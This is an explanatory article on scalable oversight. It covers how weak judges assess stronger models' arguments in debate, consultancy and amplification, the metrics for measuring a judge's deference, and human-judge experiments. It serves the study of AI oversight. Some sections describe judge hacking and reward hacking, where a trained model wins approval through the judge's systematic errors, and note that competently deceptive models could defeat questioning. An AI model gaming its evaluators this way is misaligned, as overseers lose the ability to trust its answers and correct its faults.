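# How weak judges rely on stronger models' arguments in debate and amplification

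## Why would a weak judge have to rely on a stronger model's arguments?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems doing work that their supervisors cannot do or fully check on their own. In several of its methods, a stronger model gives an answer and arguments about it, and a weaker *judge*, which may be a person or a smaller model, reads them and decides whether to accept the answer. In debate, two models argue against each other before the judge. In amplification, the judge splits the question into parts and uses a model's answers to them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018, hoping that a judge with the right kind of help could reach sound verdicts on questions beyond its own ability.

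Suppose a delivery company has a language model write a program that plans its drivers' routes, and an employee must approve the program before the company uses it. The employee can follow each line but could not have written the program, which uses a method they have never seen. It produces sensible routes on the few examples they try, but whether it always will depends on a property of the method that they cannot establish alone. They therefore have to rely partly on the model's explanation of why the method is correct, even though the model could give an equally fluent explanation for a program with a subtle fault.

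*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so someone else has to point them out, and that criticism may itself be mistaken and need its own critic. A person reviewing a program written by a stronger model is in this position, and the model that wrote the program, or another like it, is best able to find its faults. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives larger examples, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a big computer network. The results of these tasks arrive too slowly to learn from, so people fall back on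 some measurable stand-in for what they want, which a model can satisfy without serving the purpose behind it.

The reviewer's verdict decides whether the company uses the program, so one mistaken approval puts one bad program into use. The verdict can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A judge that approves the same kind of fault throughout training therefore trains the model to repeat it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that accepting a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a right one (a *false rejection*) only withholds a reward.

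*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes a set-up at Google DeepMind that uses the verdict only in this second way. The judge reads a debate about a solution, and its decision becomes the training reward. At deployment, the developers keep only the model's first answer from the debate. The judge is itself a language model because no person could review the material in time. Training needs a great many verdicts, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit its results.

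### Who argues, who picks the side and what the judge sees

In *direct answering*, the baseline, the judge gets no help from a stronger model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees a question with two possible answers and chooses one. A stronger model's arguments are worth having only if they improve on this baseline. When the task is to produce a solution, direct answering would require the reviewer to write the route program, which they cannot do. Elasky and colleagues therefore add a closer comparison, in which the judge reads the problem and the stronger model's solution without any argument. Developers already use language models as graders in roughly this way.

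In *consultancy*, one stronger model, the consultant, argues to the judge for one answer. The judge reads the argument, in some versions asks questions, and then decides. In *assigned consultancy*, the experimenter picks which answer the consultant defends. Kenton and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once the wrong one, without telling the judge which. They intend this as a worst-case model of training on human feedback, in which the feedback does not depend on whether an answer is right.

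Under *open consultancy* the model argues for its own answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a training method in which the model picks a side and justifies it, the judge estimates the probability that this side is correct, and that probability is the reward. After training, the model's pick is used as the answer without a judge, but later experiments kept the judge. Kenton and colleagues selected the assigned consultancies in which the assigned side matched the answer the consultant model gave when asked the question directly. Elasky and colleagues have the model write a solution and then defend it, as the author of the route program would. They prefer this baseline because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not endorse may argue badly, which would make any protocol compared with it look better than it is.

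*Debate* adds an opponent. In the original zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues, both models see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, but most experiments change this by assigning the sides. Kenton and colleagues give two debaters opposite answers to a two-option question, so one of them always argues for the wrong answer. Each debater sees what both have said in earlier rounds. After three rounds, by default, the judge reads the transcript but not the debaters' private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also study an open form, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it.

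*Proposer-critic debate* suits tasks that don't come with a list of possible answers. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it, the critic assesses it, and the judge rules on it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer. Neither model may then change position, and both can win or both can lose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton require the critic to attack every solution as strongly as it can, even a correct one. If a critic objects to the route program when it was free to approve it, the objection is some evidence of a fault even before the judge reads the reasons. If the critic has to object every time, the judge can rely only on the reasons.

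In *amplification*, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person who faces a question too hard to answer directly picks a smaller question that would help, and a model answers it. After several rounds, the person combines the answers into a verdict on the whole question, and the model learns to give such verdicts by itself. The reviewer might ask whether the program can ever skip a stop, and then whether it still finishes in time with two hundred stops. The judge chooses what to look into, and sees the answers to its sub-questions and perhaps only fragments of the material behind them. Unlike debate, amplification has no opposing sides, and each answer comes from an independent copy of the model rather than from a debater with a stake in the outcome.

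### Hidden information and missing ability

In 2018, few models were better than people at anything one could debate. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters an artificial advantage by letting them see a source that the judge cannot, so that they know more than the judge instead of thinking better. The usual way to do this is with a reading test. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes a version in which the debaters have a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge has not read the story and sees only what the debaters choose to quote, though the quotations are guaranteed to be genuine. This is a *hidden-information gap*. The reviewer of the route program faces a *capability gap*, because they can see the whole program but lack the skill to work out whether it is right.

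An information gap and a capability gap make different demands on a judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, a long research plan from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. Such a judge mostly needs evidence, and it can use a genuine quotation with the abilities it already has. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, Bowman (2023) points out that this design is limited because the debaters end up quoting the entire story if the debate runs long enough, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments. When the gap is in capability, the judge already has all the information. An argument can direct its attention to the right line of the program, or break one difficult step into several easy ones, but the judge must follow the argument with the same limited ability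 that made help necessary.

Kenton and colleagues expect people and very capable AI to differ in the long run in mathematical and logical reasoning as well as in knowledge, so they test both kinds of gap. Success with stories hidden from the judge would be weak evidence that a stronger model's arguments can help the reviewer with the program.

### The premise behind debate

The central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the exchange follows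 a single line of dispute down to a statement that the judge can assess without comparing every destination in the world. A false case has a weak point somewhere, and a good opponent will steer the debate towards it. For the route program, the critic might produce one list of addresses on which the program skips a stop. The reviewer only has to run the program on that list, though finding it could take great skill.

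There are formal results about idealised debates of this kind, but Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical for any particular setting. It depends on the opponent finding the flaw and the judge recognising it once shown. They worry that the judge may fail to do so, for example in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a single inference, but that inference may still contain words the judge does not understand. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes up a suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Below that level, a judge might remain undecided, which Irving and colleagues regard as acceptable, or might side with the liar, which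 they think could be disastrous.

The claim also assumes very good debaters. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, read it as a hypothesis about the limit of optimal debate, where a judge could vote against any debater caught in a lie and treat any argument the opponent failed to refute as proven. In their own work, they dropped the automatic vote against liars. Real debaters miss things, so a judge who treats unrefuted arguments as proven will accept any error the opponent overlooked.

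The other protocols need different premises. According to Roger, open consultancy works when a model with no opponent can argue more convincingly for the truth than for a falsehood. One commenter on the proposal doubted this, arguing that an expert could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert might accept whichever one they were shown. Irving and colleagues say amplification needs lying to be harder than questioning a lie when a human comes up with the questions. All these premises depend partly on the judge, so they could hold for some judges and not others.

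### Testing a protocol when someone knows the answer

Researchers can't count the reviewer's mistakes if nobody can tell whether the route program is correct. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model using some protocol, and the experimenter checks how closely they reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would if expert software engineers had trained it. In another, people who know only one of the two languages supervise a translation model.

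The experts must stay outside the procedure. In the discussion of the proposal, Cotra agreed with a commenter that training should involve neither the experts nor their data, because no experts will be available in the situation that matters. Most debate experiments use a simpler version of the proposal. Kenton and colleagues replace the experts with the *ground truth*, the known correct answers from existing test sets, which the experimenter has and the judge does not. They replace the less capable people with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster to work with. In the reading test, the expert is someone who has read the story.

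Sandwiching tests whether a protocol can raise non-experts to the level of experts. Cotra's starting assumption is that such a protocol might also raise experts above their own level. Success with the same protocol in many fields would strengthen the case for this assumption but wouldn't test it directly, because sandwiching uses questions that somebody can already answer.

### Checking an argument and deferring to its author

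A judge can reach a correct verdict without assessing anything. If the model's route programs are right nine times in ten, a reviewer who approves them all is also right nine times in ten, but has approved every faulty one. This is called *deference*, where the judge accepts the answer because the model is usually right. Julian Michael, replying to Roger's proposal, gave deference as a main reason for assigning the consultant's side by a coin toss in experiments. When half the arguments are for wrong answers, a judge who always defers scores 50 per cent, so any higher score has to come from something other than deference.

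Partial deference is harder to spot. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe a strategy in which a person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest. This can produce better results than either the person or the model alone, because the person corrects the model's errors on matters they already understand, but they need not evaluate any of the model's arguments. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, until they are approving everything at the point when the model most needs supervision. Roger observes that a judge that had come to trust the model fully during training would give it the maximum reward every time, so the model would no longer learn anything from the reward.

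*Checking* means that the verdict depends on whether the argument is sound. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating a critic's speech as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise. If the critic says that the route program fails when two customers share an address, a reviewer who checks will work through such a case. One who treats the remark as testimony will note that two models disagree about whether the program is correct, and side with whichever seems more reliable. Bowman sets a strict standard for checking, under which the human should fully understand why the answer is correct. By that standard, a judge would stay at 50–50 if the debater who had clearly argued better had still not made a complete case.

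Few judges who are weaker than the model can meet that standard throughout. The reviewer may trace one part of the program, run the critic's example and trust the model about the rest. When the program is correct, their approval looks the same whether they checked it or deferred to the model.

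## How is a judge's reliance measured?

When a model's answer is right, a judge who checks it looks the same as one who defers to the model. Researchers who know the ground truth therefore sort each verdict by whether the answer was right and whether the judge accepted it.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | true acceptance (TA) | false rejection (FR) |
| **Answer is wrong** | false acceptance (FA) | true rejection (TR) |

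In the formulas below, each abbreviation stands for the number of verdicts in that cell. Papers name the cells differently, and most call a false acceptance a false positive. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that audit another model's recommendations. It counts a rejection as the positive outcome, so its "false alarm" is a right answer that the judge rejected.

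### Why accuracy is not enough

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The two error rates treat right and wrong answers separately.

accuracy = (TA + TR) / (TA + FA + FR + TR)

false acceptance rate = FA / (FA + TR)

false rejection rate = FR / (FR + TA)

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, FA / (FA + TA), which also depends on how often the model is right. If the model is rarely wrong, even a careless judge will have a low share of wrong answers among those it accepts.

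In an invented example, two judges review the same 100 answers, 75 of which are right. Judge A accepts all 100. Judge B accepts 65 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 13% |
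| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| MCC | undefined (0 by convention) | 0.29 |

Judge B rejects ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so its accuracy is no better than that of a judge who accepts every answer without checking. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that because current models are mostly truthful, a weak judge who always trusted them could score higher than one using any oversight protocol, even though that judge would provide no oversight.

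*Macro-F1*, the main measure that Elasky and colleagues use, gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each. It is the average of two F1 scores:

F1 for right answers = 2TA / (2TA + FA + FR)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TR / (2TR + FA + FR)

Each F1 score is high only if the judge identifies most answers of that kind, right or wrong, and is usually correct when it labels an answer that way. Judge A scores 0.86 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, because it never identifies a wrong answer. Judge B scores 0.84 and 0.44. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy partly because the share of right answers varies between their tasks. The protocol can also change how readily a judge agrees with the proposer, and consultancy makes agreement more likely. A judge that had started giving the more common verdict more often would then have an advantage on accuracy.

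The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the answer is right and whether the judge accepts it.

MCC = (TA × TR − FA × FR) / √[(TA + FA)(TA + FR)(TR + FA)(TR + FR)]

It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is correct. At 0, the verdict doesn't help you guess whether the answer is right. For Judge A, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to record 0.

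Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, calculate the judge's MCC throughout training and treat a fall as the sign of *judge hacking*, in which the model wins approval through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. They chose MCC because it uses all four cells and depends less than accuracy does on the share of right answers, though it still depends on that share somewhat. If Judge B kept the same two error rates while the model improved until 95 of its 100 answers were right, the judge's MCC would fall from 0.29 to 0.16, even though the judge had become no easier to fool. A falling MCC is better evidence of judge hacking when the false acceptance rate is also rising.

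### Making half the answers wrong

The share of right answers, *s*, affects accuracy in a simple way:

accuracy = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

A judge who always defers has a false rejection rate of 0 and a false acceptance rate of 1, so its accuracy is *s*. Judge A's accuracy is therefore 75 per cent, and would be 50 per cent in assigned consultancy. Judge B would score 63 per cent in assigned consultancy if its error rates stayed the same, but those rates might change because a consultant may argue less well for an answer it would not have chosen.

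Accuracy figures from assigned consultancy apply to an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states this condition when summarizing earlier experiments, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. A judge who tends to defer loses accuracy in assigned consultancy but would lose much less with a consultant that was usually right. In a debate between two assigned answers, the judge hears a model argue for each and cannot defer to both. Every mistaken verdict accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one, so the two kinds of error occur equally often and accuracy alone is enough to measure both.

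### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to reject

Two judges may have different error rates because one is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just because one is more suspicious. Chen and colleagues separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart right and wrong answers look to the judge. The *criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before it rejects an answer.

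d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Judge B rejects 40 per cent of wrong answers and 13 per cent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.86 and a c of 0.68. A positive c means that the judge leans towards accepting. A judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious it is. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, longer accounts of how a recommendation was reached made some judges reject more right answers, though these judges still rejected nearly all the wrong ones.

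When the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, experimenters can choose the score above which an answer counts as accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) sets this threshold for each judge before training, so that the judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers, then measures how many wrong answers score above it. The judges accepted between 16 and 56 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the judge and on the model that wrote the answers. Because every judge accepts the same share of right answers, these figures fairly compare how well the judges reject wrong ones.

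Wang also reports the *area under the curve* (AUC), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To follow a judge during training, Wang keeps the threshold fixed and calculates a *fooled fraction*:

fooled fraction = (false acceptance rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

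If Judge B's false acceptance rate rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the fooled fraction would be 0.5, because the judge would now accept half of the wrong answers it used to reject.

### Asking the judge before and after

A judge may give the right verdict because it already knew the answer. A separate group that answers directly, as in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' experiments, shows how much an argument changes accuracy on average, but not whose minds it changed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead ask each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. This gives two shares:

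corrected share = wrong first opinions that became right / all wrong first opinions

overturned share = right first opinions that became wrong / all right first opinions

Final accuracy combines the errors a judge corrects with the right opinions it abandons. In another invented case, 60 of a judge's 100 first opinions are right. If it corrects 20 of its 40 errors and abandons 12 of its 60 right opinions, it finishes with 68 right. A judge that corrects 8 errors and abandons nothing also finishes with 68. Both gain eight points, although the first is far more open to persuasion, by good arguments and bad ones. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so that there was room for change in both directions.

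For advice from a single model, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also take into account whether the advice was right. The first opinion, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight cases. They leave out the four in which the advice agrees with the first opinion, since a person who ends up where they began may have relied on the advice or on themselves. The other four cases give two measures:

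relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first opinion to right advice / all cases with a wrong first opinion and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first opinions kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first opinion and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance is the share of a judge's initially wrong answers that the judge corrects when the advice is right. One minus relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the judge overturns when the advice is wrong. Neither measure applies directly to debate, because the judge there gets advice for both sides.

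A judge who always defers has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a judge who never defers has the reverse, so the two measures have to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's classification and could then change their minds. The AI was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among participants who got the advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72 per cent, which Schemmer and colleagues take to mean that people could recognise wrong advice. But when the advice contradicted them, these participants switched only 30 per cent of the time if it was right (their relative AI reliance) and 28 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and their high self-reliance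 came mostly from a reluctance to switch at all. When the words that most influenced the AI were highlighted, the switching rates were 39 and 31 per cent, which is some sign that participants could tell the difference.

Studies of people advised by AI do not all use the same measures of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten used relative AI reliance, and nine used relative self-reliance. The meaning of "over-reliance" also varies. If a person starts with a wrong opinion, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Two studies that report rates of over-reliance may therefore be counting different events.

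### Shifts in confidence, and calibration

An argument can make a judge much more or less sure without changing its verdict. One way to measure this is in *log odds*. If *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer, then

log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and the shift is the value after the argument minus the value before it. A positive shift is a move towards the truth. Going from 50 to 73 per cent is a shift of about one unit, and so is going from 90 to 96 per cent, because the odds grow by the same factor of about 2.7 in both cases. By Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the judge starts. Log odds therefore allow comparisons between judges who began with different opinions, which percentage points do not. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* uses the judge's log odds before it hears from a model as the baseline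 for its own measure, the agent score difference, which compares the judge's response to a model arguing for the true answer with its response to one arguing for the false answer.

For a language model acting as judge, Wang gets the log odds directly, by subtracting the model's raw score for the word "No" from its score for "Yes". People's ratings are harder to convert to log odds. Carro and colleagues' scale runs from 0, not at all confident, to 100, extremely confident. Someone who picks one of two answers with a confidence of 0 is presumably guessing, so the probability they assign to that answer is about 50 per cent. A judge who claims to be 100 per cent certain has infinite log odds, so a few such answers can dominate an average.

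A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it rates 80 per cent likely to be right are right. To calculate a *calibration error*, researchers group the judgments by stated probability, find the gap in each group between that probability and the share that was right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The *Brier score*, for which lower is better, is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the probability the judge gives that an answer is right and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

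A judge that defers completely can still be well calibrated. If Judge A gave every answer a 75 per cent chance of being right, its calibration error would be zero. Its Brier score would be 0.19, better than the 0.25 of a judge who always said 50 per cent. But its confidence would be the same for the 25 wrong answers as for the 75 right ones. Confidence helps with supervision only if it is higher for correct verdicts than for mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues test this by keeping only the verdicts that meet a confidence threshold. After a debate, 61 per cent of their human judges' verdicts were correct. This rose to 75 per cent among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, but only 28 per cent of verdicts reached that level.

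Calibration also depends on the answers used to establish it. Wang adjusts each judge's scores to match how often answers were right before training, but training then changes the answers. The judge gave a score of 0.82 to one solution written during training in which the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

### Which error does more harm as a reward?

Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances are the worse error, but they did not test this by training a model on the verdicts they measured. Their argument also understates the harm of false rejections under some training methods. Wang's method, for example, has the model attempt each problem eight times and scores each attempt against the average of the eight. With yes-or-no verdicts, if the judge accepts four of the eight, training discourages a wrongly rejected answer as strongly as it encourages a wrongly accepted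 one.

There is still good reason to worry more about false acceptances, because they reinforce the fault itself. But if the judge rejects a model's right answers in one form, the model can still earn rewards by giving right answers in another. Wang's results are consistent with this, since the judges came to accept more answers while accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. However, the experiment did not compare the two kinds of error.

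The danger is greatest on hard questions, where most answers are wrong. If only 25 of the model's 100 answers were right and Judge B kept its error rates, the judge would accept about 22 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

A trained critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, so it can learn to make the judge reject correct solutions, just as the proposer learns to make it accept incorrect ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose MCC partly because it can detect hacking in either direction.

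## How often do judges accept wrong answers from a single adviser?

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment to follow Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the simplest kind of help, an ordinary chat with a model that often got the answers wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes per question.

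People working with the model did better than either did alone. On MMLU, people and the model each scored 57 per cent alone, and people who could talk to the model scored 75 per cent. On QuALITY, people scored 49 per cent, the model 59 per cent, and the two together 77 per cent. With the best prompting method tested, the model alone scored 66 per cent on MMLU and 67 per cent on QuALITY.

These averages come from four people on each task. A fifth person had done far better than the rest without help, and better than the model. The researchers excluded that person's results because sandwiching needs judges who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do in real supervision.

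Talking to the model made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the four people's answers, the group had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. They also saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because the participants knew too little about the subject to check them.

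### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, turned each option into a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. But when Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts, they found that accuracy on MMLU was highest when people sent no messages. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

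This pattern is consistent with people answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain, though it doesn't prove that participants used it. MMLU questions have four options, so people who knew 43 per cent of the answers and guessed the others would score 57 per cent alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model was right on 57 per cent of those questions, they would score about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that Bowman and colleagues' participants scored. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others.

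The lengths of the conversations don't prove it either. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people use.

On QuALITY, conversations were about 4.5 messages long whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants had no time to read the story, so they could know little in advance. Several asked the model for quotations or searched the story for names and objects the model had mentioned. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people were checking, although they mostly checked whether a passage supported an answer.

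### Questions that people could not answer alone

People will have less knowledge of their own to add as models learn more, so Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary study with questions that most people could barely answer without help. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first opinion, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The instructions taught them the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly beforehand and one incorrectly.

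Participants' first opinions were right 55 per cent of the time. Half the participants went straight into the conversation and ended with 69 per cent correct, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. The other half first read two arguments from the model, one for each option, in a kind of one-turn debate, and ended with 73 per cent correct, which was not significantly different from 75. They also did better than the first half on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

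Each of the 192 participants received one wrong answer from the model. Of these participants, 72 ended up favouring the right answer, while the other 120, or about 62 per cent, sided with the model's original answer or remained undecided. Participants' overall accuracy of 71 per cent implies that they also failed to accept about 18 per cent of the model's right answers.

The 72 successes overstate how often participants caught the model's mistakes. In 20, the model argued for the right option during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. Another 12 came from slips, prior knowledge, outside help or luck. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from several of its replies. This questioning depends on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail against a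 model that deceives competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the preliminary study spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, without other AI tools, they gave a final judgment. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

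GPT-4 also gave half the participants six guiding questions they could research to check its answer. They scored 73 per cent, and those without this guidance scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every answer without research would have scored 75 per cent. A separate group of ten people, who researched the original questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, averaged 73 per cent.

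| Experiment | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | 55% | 75% | 69%, or 73% with arguments for both options |
| Recchia and colleagues, main | 73% (ten people, with online research) | 75% | 74%, or 73% with guidance |

A score of 74 per cent means about 35.5 right answers out of 48, compared with 36 for always accepting the model's answer. Participants gained a point when they rejected one of the model's wrong answers and lost one when they rejected a right answer, so on average they rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. For example, a participant with about this score who rejected four of the 12 wrong answers must also have rejected four or five of the 36 right ones.

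Such a participant, like the invented Judge B, can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent but is no more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and the participant's rejection rates stayed the same, they would reject about seven right answers for every wrong one.

Individual scores also suggest that people relied heavily on the model. People who deferred to it completely would all get the same score, and scores in the group without guidance had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people who never saw the model's answers. Two of those ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who did see the answers, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to tell whether seeing the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores.

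### Why did research make people surer of wrong answers?

On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Over the whole process, their confidence rose about 0.7 units of log odds less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so they did respond to the truth to some degree.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In written explanations, participants often treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. Another didn't understand the legal question well enough to decide, and followed the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

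Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer if a search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. A short search by someone who doesn't know the subject often misses contradictions. People who weigh evidence correctly can still be misled about a particular question, but research should on average make them less confident in wrong answers.

However, the experiment does not isolate confirmation bias. There were only 12 wrong answers, and the online material about those questions may have been unusually misleading. A better test would measure confidence in the same wrong answers among people who had not seen the model endorse them. The ten people without assistance were too few for this comparison, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to that group.

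If confirmation bias is the cause, it could affect protocols other than consultancy. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges often know, or can guess, what the model would answer. Someone assessing whether a model is safe may expect that it is because it has been reliable on everything else, and that expectation could influence their verdict before any debate begins.

The experiment gives fairly firm evidence that this particular guidance did not help. Scores varied so little between participants that a benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely. But the guidance was mediocre. Experts who reviewed it for the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the guidance than without it. The researchers then offered a $15 bonus for most right answers and let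 people stop once further research seemed pointless. The remaining 39 participants did about equally well with and without guidance.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple protocols and two-option questions. The results might differ with expert judges, easier material or a debate over several turns.

### Should the adviser choose its own side?

These results look disappointing partly because Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the model chooses its side, so a judge who always deferred to it would score 75 per cent. If a coin toss had assigned the model's side, always deferring would have scored 50 per cent, and a protocol that brought people to 65 per cent would have looked like a success.

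In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that researchers should use the open version as their baseline. Assigned consultancy is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so debate should almost always beat it. An open consultant can also use abilities that an assigned one cannot. Suppose only a long calculation can settle whether a mathematical statement is true. A consultant assigned to defend the statement has little reason to start a calculation that might refute it, while an open consultant can finish the calculation and defend the result. Open consultancy is also simpler than debate, so Roger thinks researchers who propose debate should show that it works better.

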